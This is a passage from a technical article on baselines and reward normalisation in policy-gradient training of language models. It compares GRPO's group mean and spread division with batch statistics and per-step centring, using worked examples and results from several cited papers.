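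$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = b(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The proof puts no condition on the value of $b(x)$, so even a badly mistaken baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

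GRPO's group mean does not quite meet the condition, since it includes the reward of the response itself. With $G$ responses, the difference between a reward and the group mean equals $(1-1/G)$ times the difference between that reward and the mean of the others. The mean of the others is independent of the response, so the expected gradient keeps its direction and is multiplied by $1-1/G$ for every prompt, or 7/8 for a group of eight.

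The theorem describes the average over all the responses that the policy could give. A training step uses only a few of them.

### One mean for unlike prompts

If a hard prompt's two sampled responses score 0.2 and 0.3, and an easy prompt's score 0.8 and 0.9, the mean of all four is 0.55. Subtracting this mean gives the better response to the hard prompt an advantage of −0.25 and the worse response to the easy prompt +0.25. Subtracting a separate mean for each prompt gives the better response to each prompt +0.05 and the worse one −0.05.

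Suppose the policy has only these two possible responses to the hard prompt and gives each half of the time. Making one less likely then makes the other more likely by the same amount. With a baseline of 0.55, a sample of the better response pushes the policy 0.25 units in the wrong direction, and a sample of the worse one pushes it 0.35 units in the right direction. The average push is 0.05 in the right direction, the same as with the prompt's own mean of 0.25, which is consistent with the theorem. But each push differs from that average by 0.30, so it takes 36 samples to bring the standard error down to 0.05, the size of the average push. With the prompt's own mean, every sample pushes the policy by 0.05 in the right direction.

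A language model has far more than two possible responses. If every sampled answer to a hard prompt gets a negative advantage, training shifts some probability from those answers to unsampled ones, which may be worse.

The mix of prompts determines which responses get the wrong sign. In a large batch where a share $h$ of the prompts are hard, like the one above, and the rest are easy, the mean is $0.85 - 0.6h$. The better hard response has a positive advantage only if more than 92% of the prompts are hard, and the worse easy one has a negative advantage only if fewer than 8% are. Suppose the batch also includes a single prompt of medium difficulty, with responses that score 0.5 and 0.6. When 30% of the batch is hard, the mean is 0.67 and both responses get negative advantages. When 70% is hard, the mean is 0.43 and both get positive advantages, even though the policy and the responses are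 the same. With a running mean, the signs also depend on the prompts in earlier steps.

When rewards are either 0 or 1, any mean between 0 and 1 gives every correct response a positive advantage and every wrong one a negative advantage, so a shared mean cannot reverse a sign. Unlike the group mean, though, it gives nonzero advantages when a group's responses are all correct or all wrong. A good outcome can get a negative advantage only if the reward is graded, like a reward model's score, or includes an extra term such as a length penalty.

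### Evidence from translation and search

An early example with graded rewards comes from machine translation. In *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*, Donato, Yu and colleagues (2022) rewarded a model for the overlap between its translation and a human one. Some sentences are harder to translate, so their translations tend to score low under any policy. The researchers drew ten source sentences from an English–Chinese training set, sampled translations of each, and compared two ways of normalising the rewards. When they used the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, the sign of the normalised reward depended largely on the source sentence and much less on the quality of the translation. Every sentence had both positive and negative examples when they used a separate mean and standard deviation for each sentence, as GRPO does.

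Training consistently ended in a catastrophic drop in performance with both PPO, which used batch statistics, and the simpler algorithm REINFORCE, which subtracted a moving average. Donato and colleagues attribute this to the one-sided signs. With each update, the policy concentrates on fewer translations of the easy sentences and spreads its probability more widely over translations of the hard ones, until training diverges. Neither their own method nor minimum risk training, an older method, showed the drop. The loss in minimum risk training weights each reward by the translation's share of the probability of all sampled translations of the same sentence. Its gradient therefore subtracts a weighted mean reward for that sentence, which is consistent with their explanation.

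Averaged over nine translation tasks, their method scored 27.8 on BLEU, the standard 100-point measure of overlap, compared with 26.4 for PPO and 25.9 for the model before reinforcement learning. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so the later collapse does not affect them. In an ablation, most of the gain came from the normalisation by sentence. The ablation changed the mean and the divisor together, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the mean alone.

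Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, trained a model to add words to search queries and documents so that a search engine would rank the relevant documents higher. The reward was a ranking score between 0 and 1. Under batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean shared across groups, all advantages had the same sign in 63.9% of groups when the engine matched keywords, and in 84.4% when it compared numerical representations of the texts. Subtracting each group's own mean prevents this, because the advantages in a group then sum to zero.

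Many of these one-sided groups contained little to learn from. Each batch included many irrelevant documents, and adding words to them seldom changed the ranking, so the rewards within at least 94% of groups were almost equal. Subtracting a shared mean pushes such a group strongly in one direction when it should barely be pushed at all. The researchers therefore subtracted the group mean and did not divide by the group's spread, which would have magnified the tiny differences. They also gave documents less weight than queries. On a medical collection, the trained model scored 0.403 with the keyword engine, up from 0.363 before training, and 0.384 with the other engine, up from 0.371. Batch normalisation brought almost no improvement with the keyword engine and did worse than the untrained model with the other.

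### The case for batch statistics

In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead recommend taking the mean and standard deviation from the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more. They argue that statistics from a group of four or eight responses are noisy and biased, and that comparing each response only with the policy's other answers to the same prompt makes the policy overfit to the training prompts.

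Their proof of bias models the rewards for one prompt as $r_i = \theta + \epsilon_i$, where $\theta$ is the policy's true average on the prompt and $\epsilon_i$ is independent Gaussian noise. For a group of $N$ responses with standard deviation $D$, GRPO's advantage satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i\mid\epsilon_i] = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)\epsilon_i\;\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{D}\,\middle|\,\epsilon_i\right].$$

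The factor $1-1/N$ is the uniform shrinkage described above. The last factor causes the distortion, because an extreme reward increases the spread it is divided by. The proof is therefore an objection to dividing by the spread of a small group, not to subtracting the group's mean.

Hu and colleagues add that the bias vanishes as $N$ grows, and conclude that the statistics should be computed over the whole batch. But the proof assumes that all $N$ rewards share the same $\theta$, which holds only for responses to one prompt. The batch mean converges to $\bar\theta$, the average over all prompts, so the centred reward becomes $\epsilon_i + (\theta_x - \bar\theta)$, where $\theta_x$ is the average reward for prompt $x$. The term in brackets, which measures how easy the prompt is, does not change the expected gradient, by the baseline theorem, but it adds noise.

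Which mean is noisier depends on the data. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of rewards within a prompt and $\tau^2$ the variance of the average reward between prompts. If the baseline is the mean of the other $k-1$ responses to the prompt, the centred reward has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/(k-1)$. With the mean of a very large batch, it has variance $\sigma^2+\tau^2$. The group mean is therefore less noisy when

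$$\tau^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{k-1}.$$

In the example with the hard and the easy prompt, $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.3$, so subtracting the group mean gives a variance of 0.005 even at $k=2$, while subtracting the batch mean gives 0.0925. For rewards of 0 and 1, with success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, $\sigma^2$ averages 1/6 and $\tau^2$ is 1/12. The two baselines are then equally noisy at $k=3$, and the group mean is less noisy in larger groups. Keeping only prompts of similar difficulty reduces $\tau$, which can make the batch mean the less noisy baseline.

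The overfitting argument is harder to justify in theory. A policy cannot choose its prompts, so the policy that does best on each prompt also does best overall. The experiments nevertheless favour REINFORCE++ in several cases:

| Training task | Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, scored by a reward model | Chat-Arena-Hard score | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| 30 competition problems | AIME 2025, one attempt | 0.0 | 2.5 |
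| 30 competition problems | AIME 2025, 16 attempts | 0.4 | 40.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Average over difficulty levels | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics, from a base model | AIME 2024, eight attempts | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| Mathematics, from a base model | MATH-500, one attempt | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics with Python tools | Average of five competitions | 22.6 | 24.1 (group-mean variant) |

AIME is an American mathematics competition. The largest difference came from training on only 30 problems. The GRPO-trained model solved 95% of these, compared with 71% for the REINFORCE++ model, but it solved almost none of the next year's problems.

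These results do not show that a batch mean is better than a group mean. The comparisons on chat, puzzles and mathematics without tools replace both the mean and the divisor. In the mathematical tasks the rewards are also pass or fail, so a shared mean could not give a correct answer a negative sign. The chat experiment uses graded rewards. In it, REINFORCE++ with one response per prompt matched GRPO with four, and moved the policy much less from its starting point. A shared mean can evidently work with graded rewards, perhaps because average scores differ little between chat prompts.

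For tool use, Hu and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the group mean first and then normalises over the batch. The centred rewards already average zero, so the second step only divides them all by the same number. In the earlier example, the better response to either prompt gets +1 and the worse one −1. They recommend this variant when many episodes are uninformative, as often happens in multi-turn tool use, and the plain version when prompts are diverse or only one response per prompt is practical. For the harder tasks, they therefore keep the group mean and reject only the group's divisor. A different KL penalty may also contribute to the variant's lead over GRPO in the table.

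### Groups with mixed outcomes

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, find a different bias, in the group mean itself. They consider rewards of 0 and 1 and a policy that solves a prompt with probability $p$. Over all groups, the mean reward $\hat p$ is an unbiased estimate of $p$. But groups whose rewards are all equal produce no update, and among the remaining groups $\hat p$ is too high on average when $p<1/2$ and too low when $p>1/2$. For example, if the true success rate is 1%, a group of eight that produces an update still has at least one correct response, so its mean is at least 1/8.

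For $p = 0.1$ and eight responses, 43% of groups contain no correct response. In the mixed groups, the mean reward averages 0.176. A correct response should get an advantage of 0.9 but gets 0.79 on average, while a wrong one should get −0.1 but gets −0.17. On easy prompts the pattern is reversed, and wrong responses get too small a penalty.

This bias does not by itself turn the expected update in the wrong direction. The groups without an update contribute zero, and with them included a correct response averages 0.7875 and a wrong one −0.0875. Both are 7/8 of the true value, the same uniform shrinkage as before. The bias also does not change the balance between prompts if the algorithm replaces uniform groups with new ones, as DAPO does. A hard prompt yields a larger average update per kept group, but fewer of its groups are kept, and the two effects cancel. These calculations apply to subtracting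 the mean without dividing by the group's spread.

To correct the bias, Yang and colleagues track the policy's overall success rate across batches and compare each group's mean with it. On prompts harder than average for the policy, they enlarge the advantages of correct responses and shrink those of wrong ones. On easier prompts, they do the reverse. With GRPO and a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.7% in mathematics and from 64.2% to 66.8% in programming. The mathematics gain was still 1.3 to 1.6 points when a fixed threshold replaced the tracked success rate. On one mathematics benchmark, the improvement came almost entirely from the hardest problems. The expected gradient needed no correction, so the method more likely helps by giving rare successes on hard prompts more weight than the average reward alone would justify.

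### Choosing between a value network and the group mean

A value network can predict a different baseline for each prompt and each point in a response, but early in training its predictions may be worse than a simple mean. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, switch between the two according to the explained variance,

$$\text{ev} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G-\hat V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)},$$

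where $G$ is now the return of a response and $\hat V$ the network's prediction. EVPO computes this for each group at each step. If the result is positive, it uses the network's predictions as the baseline, and otherwise it uses the mean return of the group. Suppose four responses have returns of 1, 0, 0 and 1. If the network predicts 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, the explained variance is 0.5 and EVPO uses the network. If it predicts 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, the explained variance is −0.48 and EVPO uses the mean, 0.5.

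The sign of the explained variance (ev) is the right criterion under the paper's assumptions. If the network's error has variance $P_A$, the true values vary between states with variance $P_B$, and chance adds variance $R$ to the returns, then $\text{ev} = (P_B-P_A)/(P_B+R)$. This is positive exactly when $P_A$ is smaller than $P_B$, the variation that a constant baseline misses.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
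|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake (navigation on slippery ice) | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

The figures are each method's best validation success rate, on 32 queries per task with 16 attempts each. On Sokoban, the value network predicted worse than a constant for about the first 150 steps. Pan and colleagues also tried thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2, and zero worked best.

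The rule can fail when the source of reward shifts, because explained variance stays the same if all the network's predictions are too high by the same amount. If each prediction in the first example rises by 0.6 relative to the returns, as might happen after a stricter grader lowers every score, the explained variance is still 0.5 and EVPO continues to use the network. The first response, with a return of 1 and a prediction of 1.3, now gets an advantage of −0.3 although it succeeded. Replacing the variance of the errors with their mean square would reveal the offset.

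### Subtracting a mean from every step

A different failure occurs when an algorithm subtracts a mean from the reward at each step of an episode. Subtracting a mean $m$ changes the undiscounted return of a $T$-step episode from $\sum_t r_t$ to $\sum_t r_t - mT$. This penalises every step if $m$ is positive and rewards every step if $m$ is negative. This is why PPO's reward scaling leaves the mean in place. Subtracting it would cancel all the reward that the pole-balancing agent gets by lasting longer. The baseline theorem does not apply, since the agent's actions determine $T$ and therefore the total amount subtracted.

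Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe the opposite case in *Reward Centering*. An agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal should take the shortest route. Subtracting the mean reward of −1 makes every step worth 0, so all routes become equally good.

Yu, Zhang and Xu's *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) shows that centring can be useful for a reward term that is not part of the task. The algorithm they studied adds a bonus for random behaviour at each step to encourage exploration. In a small test environment, each step had a task reward of −0.05 but initially received a bonus of about 0.14, so the agent avoided the goal because reaching it would end the episode. A simulated walking robot did the splits and stayed on the ground, which prolonged the episode and collected more bonuses. Subtracting a running mean from only the bonus reduced the problem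 without changing the task reward. Removing the bonus from the reward worked at least as well on the harder walking course.

### Tasks that never end

In a continuing task, such as managing a queue of jobs, there are no episodes and the aim is a high average reward per step. All policies run for the same unlimited time, so subtracting a constant from every reward does not change their order. It can also make learning much easier. For a policy with average reward $\bar r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, the value of a state $s$ is a sum of three terms:

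$$V(s) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} + d(s) + \delta(s).$$

The first term is the same for all states. The second contains the differences between states, which matter for choosing actions, and the third goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In a three-state example by Naik and colleagues with an average reward of 1, the values at $\gamma = 0.99$ are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. After centring they are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, so a value network no longer has to learn a large constant before it can represent the small differences.

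In their queueing task, the values learned at $\gamma = 0.999$ had a typical size of 1,434 without centring and 0.51 with it. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all rewards substantially changed learning without centring but hardly affected learning with it. The estimated average can still lag after a shift. An error of 0.1 in that estimate moves every value by $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 at $\gamma=0.99$, but moves them all equally.

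*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested centring on 15 simulated robot tasks. In tasks where the robot could fall and start again, the study penalised each reset and continued to count later rewards. Centring increased the average reward, measured as the gain over a random policy, by 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 8.5% for PPO. Most of SAC's figure comes from a 2,273% gain on one swimming task, and its average over the other 14 tasks is about 7%. Adding 100 to every reward severely damaged nearly all the runs without centring, and centring removed this effect.

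### Language agents that take many steps

Language agents usually work in episodes of varying length, so the warning about per-step subtraction applies to them. Suppose an agent succeeds half of the time and takes ten steps on average. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the mean reward per step is 0.05. If success earns 0 and failure −1, the mean is −0.05. The two schemes rank episodes identically before centring, but subtracting the mean from every step gives these returns:

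| Episode | Rewards of 1 and 0, centred | Rewards of 0 and −1, centred |
|---|---|---|
| Success in 5 steps | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Success in 30 steps | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| Failure after 5 steps | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Failure after 30 steps | −1.50 | 0.50 |

The first scheme ranks a slow success below a quick failure, so the agent learns to give up early. The second ranks a long failure above a quick success, so the agent learns to stall.

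The problem arises when episodes differ in length, a grader scores each step or tool call, and the algorithm centres these scores before adding them up. For example, an episode with eight steps that score 0.6 each is better than one with two steps that score 0.5 each, both by total and by average. But if the mean score is 0.7, their centred totals are −0.8 and −0.4, so the better episode gets the lower value. The problem does not arise when the algorithm adds up an episode's rewards first and then subtracts one baseline from the total, as GRPO does with a single reward for the final result.

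## Dividing by the spread, and which prompts and tasks get the weight

Dividing an advantage by a positive spread changes its size but not its sign. If all prompts share one constant divisor, the division has the same effect as changing the learning rate. GRPO gives each prompt its own divisor, so the division also changes how much an improvement on one prompt counts relative to an improvement on another.

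### The weight on easy and hard prompts

Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. In a very large group the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO's advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

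At $p = 0.5$, a correct response gets 1 and a wrong one gets −1. At $p = 0.99$, they get 0.10 and −9.95.

Without the division, the expected gradient for the prompt is $\nabla_\theta p$, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The division multiplies it by

$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This weight is 2 at $p = 0.5$, 3.3 at 0.1 or 0.9, and about 10 at 0.01 or 0.99. A one-percentage-point increase in the success rate therefore counts about five times as much on a prompt that the policy solves 1% or 99% of the time as on one that it solves half the time.

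The slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $w(p)$, so with large groups GRPO follows the gradient of the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over all prompts. Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the spread, follows the gradient of the average of $p$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, credit the arcsine result to Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, and add that statisticians have long used the same transformation to give measured proportions a constant variance. The result applies to the first update after sampling, before clipping has any effect, and leaves out the KL penalty.

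Both averages are highest when the policy solves every prompt, but they can rank two imperfect policies differently. Suppose one policy solves two prompts 50% and 99% of the time, and another solves them 60% and 94% of the time. The second has the higher average success rate, 77% against 74.5%. The average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is 2.26 for the first and 2.21 for the second, so the first scores higher under GRPO's objective. The difference in ranking matters only if the policy has to give up some success on one prompt to gain it on another.

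### Why updates still shrink at the extremes

A weight of 10 does not mean that nearly solved prompts produce the largest updates. Bay and Yearick derive the exact update for one group of $G$ responses, $k$ of them correct. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ the average over the wrong ones. The correct responses together contribute $\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\sigma}\,\bar s_+$, and the wrong ones contribute the same multiple of $-\bar s_-$. Since $\sigma^2 = k(G-k)/G^2$, the sum is

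$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the factor in front of the contrast $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ is $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. If the contrast stays the same, both methods' updates shrink as the success rate on a prompt approaches 100%, but GRPO's shrinks more slowly. In a large group, going from 50% to 99% success reduces the factor from 0.5 to 0.1 for GRPO and from 0.25 to 0.01 for Dr. GRPO.

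Groups of ordinary size weaken the reweighting considerably. At a success rate of 99%, 92% of groups of eight are entirely correct and produce no update. Averaging $\sigma$ over all possible values of $k$ and dividing by $p(1-p)$ gives the weight that such groups really put on an improvement:

| Success rate | Weight, very large groups | Weight, groups of 8 | Average update, GRPO, groups of 8 | Average update, Dr. GRPO, groups of 8 |
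|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.86 | 0.464 | 0.219 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.33 | 2.33 | 0.209 | 0.079 |
| 5% or 95% | 4.59 | 2.47 | 0.117 | 0.042 |
| 1% or 99% | 10.05 | 2.61 | 0.026 | 0.009 |

The last two columns assume a contrast of 1. As the success rate approaches 0 or 1, the weight approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight responses. An improvement at a 99% success rate therefore counts 1.4 times as much as one at 50%, not five times.

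Bay and Yearick estimate the effect on real problems from Big-Math, using results from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that attempted each of 215,608 problems 64 times. Problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO with very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO, so the difficulty weighting shifts less than 3% of the total update at that group size.

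The same simulation gave each of 6,000 prompts its own one-parameter policy and trained it for 150 steps. On the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, the success rate reached 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Part of GRPO's lead may come from larger steps. Because $\sigma$ is never above 0.5, dividing by it at least doubles every update, so GRPO learns faster on all prompts if both methods have the same learning rate. The simulation also cannot show what happens when prompts compete, since they share no parameters.

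### One divisor for the whole batch

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch scales all prompts in a step equally, so it does not favour easy or hard ones. But it makes the step size depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose the policy always solves 90% of the prompts in a batch and solves the other 10% half of the time. After subtracting each group's mean, the rewards are 0 on the prompts it always solves and +0.5 or −0.5 on the others. The variance over the batch is $0.1\times 0.25 = 0.025$ and the standard deviation is 0.158, so dividing by it multiplies every advantage by 6.3. If the policy instead solves every prompt half of the time, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the multiplier is 2.

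A correct response to the same prompt, from the same policy, therefore gets an advantage of 3.16 in the first batch and 1 in the second. If a share $f$ of the prompts has a success rate of 50% and the rest are solved, the multiplier is $2/\sqrt f$. The average update over the batch is proportional to $\sqrt f$ with the division and to $f$ without it, so when $f$ falls from 100% to 10%, the average update shrinks by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10. The division partly makes up for the missing signal by making the updates much larger on the few prompts that still provide one.

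These figures depend on whether the program computes the spread from centred or raw rewards. The raw rewards in the first batch have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.218, so using them gives a multiplier of 4.6 instead of 6.3. The figures also depend on whether the program first discards groups whose advantages are all zero. *Magistral* subtracts the group mean, discards these groups, and then normalises over each minibatch. Solved prompts produce such groups, so adding them to the training data does not change the multiplier.

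Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, point out that AdamW, a common variant of Adam, does not fully cancel out a scaling factor that varies from step to step. A batch divisor varies this way whenever a curriculum or filter changes the share of informative prompts.

### When rewards bunch together

As a policy masters its training data, the rewards become nearly equal and the divisor shrinks. In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues tested the consequences using base models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, with 128 prompts per step and eight responses to each. One training set had 5,000 easy problems, mostly at primary-school level, and a second had 5,000 problems weighted towards the hardest in a large collection. They tested the trained models on six mathematics benchmarks.

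They first compared batch statistics with and without dividing by the standard deviation. On the easy data, the standard deviation quickly fell to a low value, and training was more stable and more accurate without the division. On the hard data, the standard deviation stayed fairly high, and the two versions performed about equally well.

Liu and colleagues attribute the instability to very large gradients caused by a very small divisor. But batch normalisation always gives the advantages a standard deviation of 1, so they become more unequal while their typical size stays the same. When 99% of the responses in a batch are correct, each failure gets −9.95 and each success gets 0.10, so most of the update depends on a few responses. Without the division, a failure gets −0.99.

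Their second comparison kept the group mean and varied only the divisor. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked clearly better than dividing by the group's, and they recommend combining it with the group mean. They attribute the gain to the batch's standard deviation being larger, which keeps gradients small. That is plausible for hard data, where outcomes vary widely across the batch. On easy data, the group's standard deviation can be the larger one. A mixed group of eight pass-or-fail rewards has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, compared with 0.158 or 0.218 for the mostly solved batch in the example. The gain on easy data may instead come from giving all mixed groups the same divisor.

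The standard deviation of graded rewards has no such lower limit. If a reward model scores seven responses at 4.00 and one at 3.99, the group's standard deviation is 0.0033, and the last response gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer among seven correct ones. A difference of 0.01 may be only noise in the reward model.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each reward as true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. On one prompt, the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 1, so noise makes up $0.09/1.09 = 8\%$ of the variance in reward. On another, true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so noise makes up $0.09/0.10 = 90\%$. Before dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, the first prompt's advantages are about three times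 as large as the second's. Afterwards they are equally large, so the second prompt affects the policy as much as the first, although nearly all of its signal is noise.

They tested the division on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. A reward model scored the responses. Two further versions multiplied this quality score by a measure of how much a response differed from the others in its group, in wording or in meaning. The figures are percentage win rates, judged by GPT-4o, and the average number of distinct answers in repeated sampling.

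| Reward | AlpacaEval, with → without division | Arena-Hard creative writing, with → without | Distinct answers, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Eight of the nine comparisons favour leaving out the division, and the one exception is well within the error of about 3 to 4 points on the Arena-Hard scores. The cause of the benefit is less certain, because Li and colleagues did not measure or vary the noise, and removing the division also changes the overall size of the updates. They found that the division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards, which they attribute to the absence of noise. But pass-or-fail rewards also limit how small a group's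 spread can be, which would prevent the worst magnification even if the grader made mistakes.

A proof in Wang, Gui and colleagues' *RAGEN-2* (2026) puts the same problem in terms of the gradient. For a prompt $x$ with $K$ responses, let $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variance of the noise in the reward, $\mathrm{RV}(x)$ the total variance of the reward, and $s$ the gradient of a response's log-probability. When GRPO divides by $\sqrt{\mathrm{RV}(x)}$, the mean squared error of the estimated gradient is at least

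$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\mathrm{RV}(x)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert s\rVert^2\right].$$

The middle factor is the share of the reward variance that is noise, 8% and 90% for the two prompts above. The bound therefore rises as the true differences shrink, and reaches its maximum when the reward is pure noise. Without the division, the middle factor would be $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the same for both prompts. The division scales signal and noise equally, so it leaves the signal-to-noise ratio of each prompt's gradient unchanged. It does harm when the gradients are summed across prompts, because it gives prompts with mostly noise a larger share of the total.

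The experiments in *RAGEN-2* do not favour removing the division, though. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on several tasks, with 16 attempts per prompt, and recorded each method's best success rate. GRPO and Dr. GRPO scored within one point of each other on Sokoban, mathematics questions and a number puzzle. On FrozenLake, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO 23.2%. All runs used the same learning rate, so Dr. GRPO's smaller updates may have been too small for a task with rare successes.

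Wang and colleagues' remedy is to drop the prompts with the lowest reward variance at each step. On Sokoban, this raised GRPO from 12.1% to 21.1% and left Dr. GRPO almost unchanged at 11.7%, as expected if dividing by the spread magnifies noise on those prompts. The pattern did not hold on FrozenLake, where the same filter lowered GRPO's result by 3 points.

### When the division changes which answer wins

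Dividing by the spread preserves the ranking of responses to a single prompt when their rewards are fixed. But if the rewards depend on a chance event that all responses in a group share, the spread also depends on that event, and the ranking can change.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied this with forecasts. The model states a probability $\hat p$ that an event will occur, and the reward is $\log\hat p$ if it occurs and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it does not. The expected reward is highest when $\hat p$ equals the true probability, so it should teach honest forecasts.

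Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and half of the responses in a group give 0.7 while the other half give 0.9. The table shows their rewards and the advantages GRPO computes from them.

| | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage for 0.7 | Advantage for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event occurs (70%) | −0.36 | −0.11 | −1 | +1 |
| Event does not occur (30%) | −1.20 | −2.30 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

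The honest forecast of 0.7 has the higher average reward, but GRPO gives 0.9 the higher average advantage. The overconfident forecast scores slightly higher than the honest one when the event occurs and much lower when it does not, but the group's spread is also small in the first case and large in the second. Dividing by the spread makes both differences the same size, so the forecast that scores higher more often gets the higher average advantage. Subtracting the mean without dividing ranks the forecasts correctly, with average advantages of +0.08 for 0.7 and −0.08 for 0.9.

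The effect reinforces itself. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulations, once most forecasts lie above 0.5, the spread of rewards is larger when the event does not occur than when it does. Dividing by this larger spread then further reduces the penalty for overconfidence, and the policy moves towards even more extreme forecasts.

The first experiment used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate, and a minimal model that picked one of 99 probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. GRPO ended up predicting 0.01 for every category with a true rate below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category with a true rate above it. In the second experiment, a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in human cells. The outcomes came from a large laboratory screen, and the model was tested on genes it had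 not seen in training. Calibration error is the average distance between the forecast probability and the observed frequency. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group and does not divide by the spread.

| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
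| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

Accuracy is almost the same for all methods because it depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 0.5, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would miss the problem. On the gene task, GRPO's reward on validation data began to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the same late step as the other methods. Stopping sooner might have given a smaller error. The synthetic experiment leaves little doubt that the division caused the miscalibration, because removing it was enough to restore calibration and the result did not depend on the clipping of updates.

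The argument applies to forecasts and to any other reward with a random element that a whole group shares. *Magistral* scores code by drawing 20 tests at random for each group and running them on every response in the group, so the group's spread depends partly on which tests are drawn. It is an open question whether this changes the ranking of programs in practice. A divisor computed from a large batch should avoid the problem, because each prompt's random draw has little effect on it.

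### The division as an adaptive step size

Ge and colleagues defend GRPO's division as a way to choose a suitable step size for each prompt. Gradient ascent overshoots if its steps are too large for the objective's curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes, so it can safely take larger steps where the curvature is lower. In a simplified model of a policy with one correct answer per prompt, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. Over a small region around the current parameters, it is at most a constant times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The division produces a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which therefore remains safe and lets the policy move faster where the curvature is low.

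From this they derive an upper limit on how slowly GRPO converges. Compared with the limit for training without the division, it contains an additional factor

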